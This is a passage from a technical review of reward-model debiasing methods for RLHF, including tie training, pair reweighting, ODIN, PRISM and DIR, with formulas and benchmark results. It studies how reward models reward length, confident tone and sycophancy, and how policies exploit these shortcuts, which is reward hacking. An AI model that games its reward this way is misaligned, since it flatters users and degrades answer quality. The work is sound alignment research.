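| DPO policy: length-controlled win rate | 33.5% | 52.5% |
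| DPO policy: characters per answer | 2,416 | 1,723 |

Answers became much shorter, although no step in the method measures length. Liu and colleagues also tested an artificial feature by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers before training, and later to some of the candidates in best-of-$N$ selection. The model trained with borrowed answers selected candidates with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. This is good evidence that the method works on features it doesn't specifically target, at least when those features depend only on the answer.

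An answer written for the prompt can agree with an opinion the user states there, but an answer taken from another prompt would do so only by chance. The added comparisons always favour the answer written for the prompt, so they may even strengthen sycophancy. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

The paper also states as a proposition that training on the combined data removes any causal effect of artifacts on the labels. This claim is too strong, because the combined data still includes the original pairs, with any preference for length they had.

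### Improving one attribute at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe a method called Crome that edits quality and leaves the spurious features alone. A language model lists the attributes that matter for a given question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then creates two kinds of training pair:

- In a causal pair, one answer is a rewrite of the other with a single attribute improved or degraded, and the better version wins.
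- In a neutral pair, two answers appear under an unrelated question and count as a tie.

The neutral pairs matter because improving an answer's quality usually changes other features too. One published example makes an answer about global warming more accurate by expanding its explanations, which also makes it longer. If that pair had only a preference label, the reward model could fit the label by rewarding length. The neutral pair puts the same two answers under an unrelated question, where the extra accuracy doesn't help but the extra length remains, so labeling them a tie discourages a preference for length.

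This works cleanly only if the model gives length the same weight for every question. A neural network could learn to score all irrelevant answers alike while still rewarding length in relevant ones. It could fit ties between borrowed answers in the same way, which may explain why those ties added so little for Liu and colleagues. Without them, the DPO policy's length-controlled win rate was 51.7% instead of 52.5%, and its answers were just as long.

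Srivastava and colleagues report gains over their baselines of up to 5.3% on RewardBench overall, 12.4% on safety and 7.1% on reasoning. They also find that the scores are more robust when an input is reworded. These results support the method as a whole but do not show how the individual weights on length, tone and formatting changed.

### Training on ties

Tie training avoids the loophole by pairing equally good answers to the original question. Each answer counts as the winner half the time, so if the model's score difference on a pair is $m$, the average loss is

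$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m),$$

which is smallest at $m = 0$. Features that the two answers share contribute nothing to $m$, so the model can reduce this loss only by reducing the contribution of features that differ.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse this for small score differences, where the logistic loss is approximately quadratic. Take one quality feature and one spurious feature. Let $m_q$ and $m_s$ be the average differences between chosen and rejected answers in each, and scale the features so that the mean squared differences are 1. Let $\rho$ be the average product of the two differences, and $t$ the fraction of ties in the training data. If the ties differ in the spurious feature as much as ordinary pairs do, the equations for the weights are

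$$\theta_q + \rho\,\theta_s = \tfrac{2}{\beta} m_q, \qquad \rho\,\theta_q + \Big(1 + \tfrac{t}{1-t}\Big)\theta_s = \tfrac{2}{\beta} m_s,$$

and the spurious weight is

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{m_s - \rho\, m_q}{1 - \rho^2 + t/(1-t)}.$$

Ties appear only in the denominator, where they penalize only the spurious weight. The theorem on tie training establishes this, and its corollary shows that the reduction grows with the fraction of ties. According to the formula, 10% ties reduce the spurious weight by 10% if $\rho = 0$, by 37% if $\rho = 0.9$ and by 85% if $\rho = 0.99$. When the two features nearly always vary together, ordinary comparisons contain little evidence about which one matters, so a few ties can be enough to have a large effect.

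If a developer only balances the data for length, $m_s$ in the numerator becomes zero. If longer answers are still better on average, $\rho$ is positive and the weight on length becomes negative. The correlation between length and score across the pairs is then zero, which is close to what Singhal and colleagues found on two of their three balanced datasets. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) cancels the average style difference between chosen and rejected answers. It likewise notes that this does not remove the leakage from content to style, so it limits the amount of training to keep the leakage small.

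Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero without ties, but it is exactly zero if annotators judge only quality and the average spurious difference is proportional to the quality difference, so that $m_s = \rho\, m_q$. In this approximation, the reward model keeps relying on the spurious feature only if the annotators are biased, the relationship between the features is less regular, or the reference policy is biased.

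With several spurious features, the ties shrink the model's reliance on every combination that varies within them, including combinations of features nobody has listed. They shrink some combinations more than others. If length and confidence have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 within the ties, the penalty for rewarding both together is 19 times stronger than the penalty for rewarding one and penalising the other. The model could therefore keep rewarding one and penalising the other for a long time.

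In experiments with linear models, ties cut the spurious weights to a third of their former size, as the corollary predicts, and even 10% ties reduced them substantially. Moya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend hotels. Price, distance to the venue, star rating and amenities determined the right choice, while irrelevant details such as street number were almost perfectly correlated with it. The test reversed this correlation.

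| Training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in the irrelevant details | 91% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ greatly in them | 92% | 87% |

In a similar experiment with a small neural network, adding more ordinary comparisons did not help. Accuracy under the reversed correlation stayed at about 25% whether the network trained on 2,000 or 128,000 comparisons. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 comparisons.

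Follow-up work on selecting ties shows that some are much more useful than others. Moya and colleagues calculate that a tie has no effect if the model already scores its two answers equally. A tie can also increase the overall reliance on spurious features, because it pushes on one combination of weights while the other weights readjust. In a linear simulation, they correctly predicted whether this reliance would rise or fall for 99.8% of ties, including all those predicted to increase it.

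One rule that takes little compute is to choose the ties on which the current model's scores differ most. On a similar hotel task, training on 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy under the reversed correlation, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. Each tie could change seven irrelevant details at once, so accuracy reflects the details' combined influence, and the model's weights on some of them may have grown.

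Finding answers of equal quality is harder outside such artificial tasks, and Moya and colleagues do not solve that problem. Approximate ties work nearly as well as exact ones if the errors are random. But if a judge gives extra credit for confidence, the pairs it rates as equal will often match a confident answer with a slightly better hesitant one. Training the model to score them equally teaches it to favor confidence over quality to the same degree as the judge.

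### Weighting pairs by their predicted effect

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) change how much each existing comparison counts, according to its estimated effect on a benchmark, rather than writing new answers. Their reward model is based on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 pairs from Skywork, the collection also used to train the four reward models of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

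The benchmark, RM-Bench, has each correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. On its Easy split the correct answer has the more elaborate style, on Normal the styles match, and on Hard the incorrect answer is more elaborate. A model that likes long, formatted answers does well on Easy and badly on Hard. The method works as follows:

1. Train the reward model normally, then sample many nearby settings of its weights that still fit the training data well.
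2. For each setting, record the loss on every training pair and on every benchmark split.
3. Compute each pair's susceptibility for each split, $\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\text{split loss},\ \text{pair loss} - \text{average loss})$. If settings that do well on the pair also do well on Hard, giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.
4. Choose a target, here a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Normal and Hard, and solve for the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should produce it.
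5. Retrain on the reweighted data. If a pair's weight is negative, swap its chosen and rejected answers.

Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard, from 42.4% to 56.6%, and fell by 14.0 points on Easy. Overall RM-Bench accuracy stayed about the same, while RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure with a finer target that treats five kinds of prompt separately. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

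| Prompts | Easy, simple target | Hard, simple target | Easy, finer target | Hard, finer target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −25.0 | +36.0 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
| Code | +0.2 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Maths | −11.4 | +13.7 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
| Harmful requests, to refuse | −6.3 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Harmless requests, to answer | −44.1 | +14.2 | −1.7 | +9.8 |
| Overall | −14.0 | +14.2 | −5.6 | +10.2 |

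The clearest off-target effect in this group of methods is the 44.1-point drop on harmless requests, where the correct response answers the request and the incorrect one refuses it. In the Easy comparisons, which pair a detailed answer with a short refusal, the model preferred the answer 96.3% of the time before the reweighting and 52.2% after. The correction for style thus weakened the model's preference for answering over refusing. Accuracy also fell by 16.8 points on the Normal split, where the styles match, although refusals may still be shorter there.

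Wang and colleagues traced much of the problem to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response is a refusal and the chosen one is more than twice as long. The average weight of these pairs had dropped to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27% of them had their labels swapped. A comparison with other pairs of similar length suggests that length explains about 60% of the reduction in weight. Resetting these weights to 1 and retraining reduced the drop on Easy from 44.1 points to 13.3 and preserved the overall improvement on Hard.

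This side effect had a different cause from the transfer in the worked example. The refusal pairs trained the model both to prefer long answers and to penalize needless refusals, so reducing their weight weakened both tendencies. Any method that discards or downweights whole comparisons carries this risk.

The simple target also failed to separate length from formatting. Pairs with longer chosen answers tended to get lower weights (correlation −0.23), as did pairs with more bullet points or headings in the chosen answer, though more weakly. The correlations with formatting almost vanished among pairs of similar length, so the reweighting acted mostly on length, although the benchmark varies both. A cruder reweighting by length alone overcorrected, making accuracy higher on Hard than on Easy, and reduced performance on RewardBench 2 much more.

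The finer target avoided the collapse on harmless requests, but it lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3 points and swapped the labels of 18% of the pairs. Wang and colleagues took both the target and the main test from RM-Bench and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent check.

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, but other models can reuse the resulting weights. Using these weights with the simple target raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 on a 27-billion-parameter one, but only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

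## Training objectives that separate several features

Unlike adding ties or reweighting comparisons, some methods change the reward model's loss, or add a part to the model that absorbs the spurious feature and that developers discard after training. The earliest deal only with length. Later ones penalise a list of features, and some try to do without a list. With all of them, the question is whether the reward still depends on unlisted features that are correlated with the listed ones.

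### A small model that absorbs length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, train two reward models together. The main one has 7 billion parameters. The second has only 560 million, learns at a higher rate and receives input with random noise added, so it should pick up only coarse patterns such as length. The loss uses a combined score:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \hat r \propto r_{\text{main}} \cdot r_{\text{small}}.$$

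This is a product of experts, an older technique that multiplies the probabilities from several models and rescales the result. If two models predict a choice with score differences $m_1$ and $m_2$, multiplying their probabilities gives

$$\frac{\sigma(m_1)\,\sigma(m_2)}{\sigma(m_1)\,\sigma(m_2) + \sigma(-m_1)\,\sigma(-m_2)} = \sigma(m_1 + m_2).$$

The main model therefore gains little from learning what the small model already explains. Reinforcement learning uses only the main model's score.

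On Anthropic's dialogue data, the correlation between length and reward fell for three base models, from 0.39 to 0.30, from 0.28 to 0.22 and from 0.18 to 0.15. One policy's answers were 15% shorter than with an ordinary reward model, and human annotators preferred them 57% of the time, counting ties as half.

The training objective does not restrict the small model to learning length. The small model can learn any shallow feature, including a confident tone, so off-target features can be discarded along with it. But it can also learn easily recognised signs of quality, and it probably did. When Shen and colleagues varied the model size, the small model's accuracy was always within a percentage point of the main model's, for example 66.7% against 67.5%. Length alone could hardly produce that accuracy, since chosen answers in the data are only a few tokens longer on average. Length was the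 only spurious feature they measured.

### One head for length and one for quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, use one network with two linear output layers, or heads. The length head gives a score $r_L$ and the quality head a score $r_Q$. Their sum has to predict the annotators' choices, and extra terms push the two apart:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta r_Q + \Delta r_L\big) + \lambda_L\big(|\rho(r_Q,\ell)| - \rho(r_L,\ell)\big) + \lambda_O\,\big|W_Q W_L^\top\big|.$$

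Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer, $\ell$ is length, $\rho$ is a correlation within the training batch, and $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are the heads' weight vectors. The middle term trains the length head's output to correlate with length and the quality head's output not to. The last term makes the weight vectors perpendicular. Developers drop the length head before reinforcement learning.

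The quality head's correlation with length was −0.03, and accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At equal answer lengths of 210 tokens or more, a GPT-4 judge scored the resulting policies higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward, with or without a length penalty. Chen and colleagues left other kinds of reward hacking to future work and did not measure confidence, agreement or formatting.

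The trouble is that a score with no correlation with length can't equal quality if quality is itself correlated with length. Suppose annotators judge quality alone, and quality has a correlation of 0.6 with length. An ordinary reward model would learn quality exactly. If the length head follows length perfectly, the quality head has to learn

$$r_Q = \text{quality} - 0.6 \times \text{length},$$

which has no correlation with length but a correlation of only 0.8 with quality. It has lost the part of quality that length predicts, and among equally good answers it prefers the short ones. The post-hoc calibration for length has the same effect.

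The method also shares the calibration's other weakness, since it computes correlations across answers to mostly different prompts. The accuracy figures suggest that the quality head still depends on length within each prompt:

| Reward model | Accuracy, chosen answer longer | Accuracy, rejected answer longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Quality head | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Annotators chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Combined with the table, this implies that the ordinary model chose the longer answer about 78% of the time and the quality head about 73%, which is still more often than the annotators did. A score that ignored length within prompts would choose the longer answer close to 50% of the time.

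### Penalties for a list of features

With $p_m(r)$ as the distribution of scores in bin $m$, the binning penalty of Wang and colleagues gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta r) + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(p_m(r),\, p_{m'}(r)\big).$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest squared difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under another, across a broad family of functions, so it detects more than a difference in mean score. A conditional version applies the MMD penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers.

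The method works for any feature that can define bins, but most of the experiments address one type of bias at a time. In the sycophancy experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen answer in 80% of the training pairs and the rejected answer in the rest. After ordinary training, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. That share was 62.6% with the penalty and 19.8% with the conditional version of the penalty.

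Two of the other experiments include results for several features. One uses three review datasets in which positive reviews always mention a particular concept, such as food. Wang and colleagues measured the bias towards three concepts in each dataset, and all nine biases shrank under both versions of the penalty. They don't say whether the penalty covered all three concepts or just the planted one, so it is unclear whether any of these reductions were off-target effects. On film reviews that mention the concept, the conditional version also cut accuracy from 72–76% to 56–61%. The model chooses only between positive and negative, so some of the drop in bias may only mean that its answers became closer to random.

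The other experiment uses 60 bins that combine age, gender and race, and measures how much each attribute affects decisions about people. When only a name indicated gender and race, the conditional version cut the effect of age from 0.261 to 0.060 but raised the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264. The average over the three attributes fell, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the increase. The results have no error bars, but they suggest that a penalty on a joint list of features won't necessarily reduce the effect of every feature on it.

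Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, put several features into a single loss with a method called PRISM:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho(r,\Phi_j)^2, \qquad K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(y_c) - \Phi_j(y_r)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\right).$$

$\Phi_j$ is the measured value of feature $j$, the $\alpha_j$ are weights that add up to one, and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls off. The theory behind $K$ treats changes of length or tone as a group of transformations that should leave the reward unchanged. $K$ is near 1 when the two answers have similar features and near 0 when they differ a lot. Subtracting it requires a wider score gap on well-matched pairs, which gives those pairs more influence on training. But $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1, so a matched pair has at most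 $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$ times the influence it would otherwise have. Most of the removal must therefore come from the second term, which penalises correlations between the score and each feature.

PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, against 84.7% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same collection of datasets. On RM-Bench, its reward scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Ye and colleagues extract all three of these features themselves, and they didn't report correlations with any feature they don't extract. They acknowledge that the method benefits from knowing the shortcuts in advance.

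The RM-Bench accuracies show that PRISM still relied partly on style. It got 90.6% of the Easy comparisons right but only 46.9% of the Hard ones, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. Its score may still depend on length within prompts, since the penalty pools prompts as ODIN's does. Or it may depend on Markdown formatting, which is not among the listed features. If so, penalizing the listed features could have increased the influence of formatting, but we can't tell whether it did without the Easy and Hard accuracies of a comparison model trained on identical data.

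Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replace correlation with mutual information, which is zero only when two variables are completely independent. Their method, DIR, aims to maximise

$$I(\text{preference};\, x, y, \bar y) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b),$$

where $y$ and $\bar y$ are the two answers and $b$ is a bias label, such as which answer is longer. Training alternates between two steps:

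1. A small classifier $q$ learns to guess $b$ from $H$, the difference between the hidden states of the two answers.
2. The reward model minimises the usual loss plus $\lambda$ times an estimate of how much the classifier can tell,

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \Big[\log q(b_i \mid H_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_j \log q(b_j \mid H_i)\Big].$$

The second term in the brackets is the classifier's average success with labels from random pairs in a batch of $B$. If the hidden states contain no information about $b$, the classifier does no better with the real labels than with the random ones. Because $b$ compares two answers to the same prompt, the method avoids the problem of pooling prompts.

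DIR modestly reduced the correlation between length and score on RM-Bench, from 0.533 to 0.468. It had a larger effect on formatting. An ordinary model trained on data with planted formatting biases preferred answers in bold 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, and DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. Accuracy rose on three of the four RewardBench categories and fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on the other.

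Li and colleagues also removed two biases together, with one classifier for length and another for sycophancy. They added "Yes, you are right." to 40% or 80% of the training data, placing it in the chosen answer 70% of the time. The sycophancy test added the phrase to the worse answer.

| Data with the phrase | Features removed | Correlation with length | Accuracy on sycophancy test | RM-Bench accuracy |
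|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | 0.481 | 82.6% | 67.3% |
| 40% | Length | 0.424 | – | 68.4% |
| 40% | Sycophancy | – | 88.6% | – |
| 40% | Both | 0.445 | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| 80% | None | 0.467 | 79.7% | 65.8% |
| 80% | Length | 0.408 | – | 68.5% |
| 80% | Sycophancy | – | 86.2% | – |
| 80% | Both | 0.424 | 85.1% | 68.9% |

Removing the biases jointly reduced each one less than removing it alone did. With 40% of the data affected, joint removal achieved about 63% of the improvement on length that single-bias removal did, and only 30% of the improvement on sycophancy. However, it gave the best overall accuracy. Li and colleagues call this a controlled trade-off. That description is fair, though each figure comes from one training run.

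Filling the empty cells, by testing the length-only model on sycophancy and the sycophancy-only model on length, would show directly whether removing one bias strengthens the other. The models already exist. This would be an easy case, though, because sycophancy and length are nearly uncorrelated here. The phrase adds only four words, and its placement doesn't depend on the rest of the answer. Biases that were already in the data, such as a confident tone, would be a harder test.

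### What removing a whole list achieves

For normally distributed features and a linear score, penalties on correlation, on MMD and on mutual information all lead to the same place if they are strong enough. Let $T$ be the listed features, $K$ the unlisted ones (quality among them) and $c$ the original weights. The closest score to the original that is independent of every listed feature is

$$r' = c_K^\top\big(f_K - \Sigma_{KT}\Sigma_{TT}^{-1} f_T\big).$$

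Logistic training also shrinks it somewhat, except in ODIN, where the length head still explains the choices that depend on length.

The unlisted features keep their weights $c_K$. Unlike in refitting with length hidden, length is still an input to the model, which uses it to cancel any correlation the other features introduce. An off-target feature's weight therefore doesn't increase, though the feature may still increase a lot in the policy's answers.

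The table uses the three-feature reward with weights of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 between length and quality. Its last three columns give the score's correlation with each feature. At a KL divergence of $D$ from the reference policy, the policy's mean for each feature rises by $\sqrt{2D}$ times that correlation, in standard deviations. At $D = 0.5$, the rise equals the correlation.

| Length–confidence correlation | Features removed | Weights on length, confidence, quality | Length | Confidence | Quality |
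|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 1, 1, 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | Length | −0.8, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | Both | −0.4, 0.2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| −0.5 | None | 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| −0.5 | Length | 0.2, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| −0.5 | Both | −0.4, −0.2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |

When confident answers tend to be short, removing length alone doubles the policy's gain in confidence and lowers its gain in quality. This is harmful bias substitution, even though the weight on confidence is still 1. Removing confidence as well stops the substitution and raises quality far above its original level, which is the main argument for joint removal. Joint removal works only for the features it targets, and only if the reference policy's answers have the same correlations as the training data.

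How much correlation with quality joint removal loses depends on how well the listed features predict quality. Length and confidence together predict 12% of its variance in this example, so the best correlation that joint removal can reach is $\sqrt{1 - 0.12} \approx 0.94$. That loss is well worth it here because the original score was badly biased. If annotators had judged quality alone, the same procedure would have lowered the correlation from 1 to 0.94 for no benefit.

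Each additional partly informative feature that is removed makes the reward score less predictive of quality. Five features that are independent of one another, each with a correlation of 0.4 with quality, together predict 80% of its variance. Removing all five leaves a score whose correlation with quality is at most 0.45, although removing any one alone would lower the maximum only slightly. Ye and colleagues extract helpfulness and creativity along with length and sycophancy. If helpfulness enters the penalty like the others, as their description implies, the loss discourages the model from rewarding much of what the developers want. Their good benchmark results suggest that the penalty was too weak to prevent this completely.

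A developer could avoid this problem by setting the reliances on length and confidence to zero, leaving only a weight of 1 on quality, but estimating those reliances correctly requires a measure of quality to hold fixed. If the regression includes only length and confidence, their coefficients also include the effect of the quality they predict, and subtracting the regression's prediction gives exactly the $r'$ above.

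### Features that nobody has named

A product of experts already removes features without a list, by betting that spurious features are the easy ones. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, bet instead that a good reward depends on a few separate factors. Their score is

$$r(x,y) = \theta^\top \Phi, \qquad \theta \sim \mathrm{Gamma}(\alpha_0,\beta_0), \qquad \Phi \sim \mathrm{Gamma}(\gamma_0,\delta_0).$$

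The vector $\theta$ says how active each factor is in this particular answer, and $\Phi$ how much each factor counts in general. Neither can be negative. The network outputs a probability distribution $q$ for these quantities instead of fixed values, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log\sigma(\Delta r)\big] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta \mid x,y)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\Phi)\,\|\,p(\Phi)\big).$$

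The first term favours factors that predict the annotators' choices. The other two keep $q$ close to the Gamma priors $p$, which push most factors towards zero. According to Duan and colleagues, sparsity in $\theta$ separates the factors within an answer, and sparsity in $\Phi$ suppresses spurious ones across the dataset. They report that the model is more robust to over-optimisation and changes in the data than strong baselines.

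The objective does not distinguish spurious factors from useful ones. If annotators reward length, a length factor helps predict their choices, so training will probably keep it. Sparsity can even concentrate a bias. Suppose annotators give length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.2, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. If a sparse model drops confidence because it contributes little, a least-squares fit raises the weight on length, already the stronger feature, to 1.1.

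The learned factors may also fail to correspond to anything real. Chen and colleagues gave their length head a direct training signal because, as they note, unsupervised learning cannot separate factors without assumptions about both the model and the data. In the standard counterexample, if length and confidence are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then so are their sum and their difference. A model with the factors "long and confident" and "long but hesitant" therefore fits the data just as well as one with the factors length and confidence.

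Identifiability theorems rule out such alternatives by assumption. They commonly assume that the text determines the factors uniquely, and that the factors' distributions vary enough with something observed, such as the topic or the source of the data. Neither assumption is easy to check for language. Even if a theorem guarantees that length can be recovered as a separate factor, it doesn't establish that length is spurious. The comparisons can't establish this either if annotators reward length, so researchers have to supply a list of spurious factors or an assumption about how they differ from real ones.

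One could also leave the reward model unchanged and train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable true reward, considering every possible true reward whose correlation with the learned score is at least $\kappa$ under the reference policy. This method doesn't require specifying any feature, and it seems to protect against all of them at once.

In the linear model, it changes nothing. Scale all rewards to unit variance, and let $c$ be the weights of the learned score. Any shift in the features' means can be written as $\Sigma(sc + d)$, where $s$ is the amount of movement in the direction the score favours and $d$ is movement that the score doesn't register, so that $c^\top\Sigma d = 0$. For $s > 0$, the worst-case gain in true reward is

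$$\kappa s - \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{d^\top\Sigma d},$$

and the KL divergence is $(s^2 + d^\top\Sigma d)/2$. Any $d$ other than zero uses up divergence and lowers the worst case. The best policy therefore has $d = 0$, which is what ordinary KL-regularised training already produces. If the learned score rewards length and confidence, the robust policy becomes longer and more confident too, because the set of possible true rewards includes some that value both. With non-linear rewards the two policies can differ. But to steer the policy away from confidence in particular, the developer has to exclude the rewards that value it, and that means naming confidence after all.
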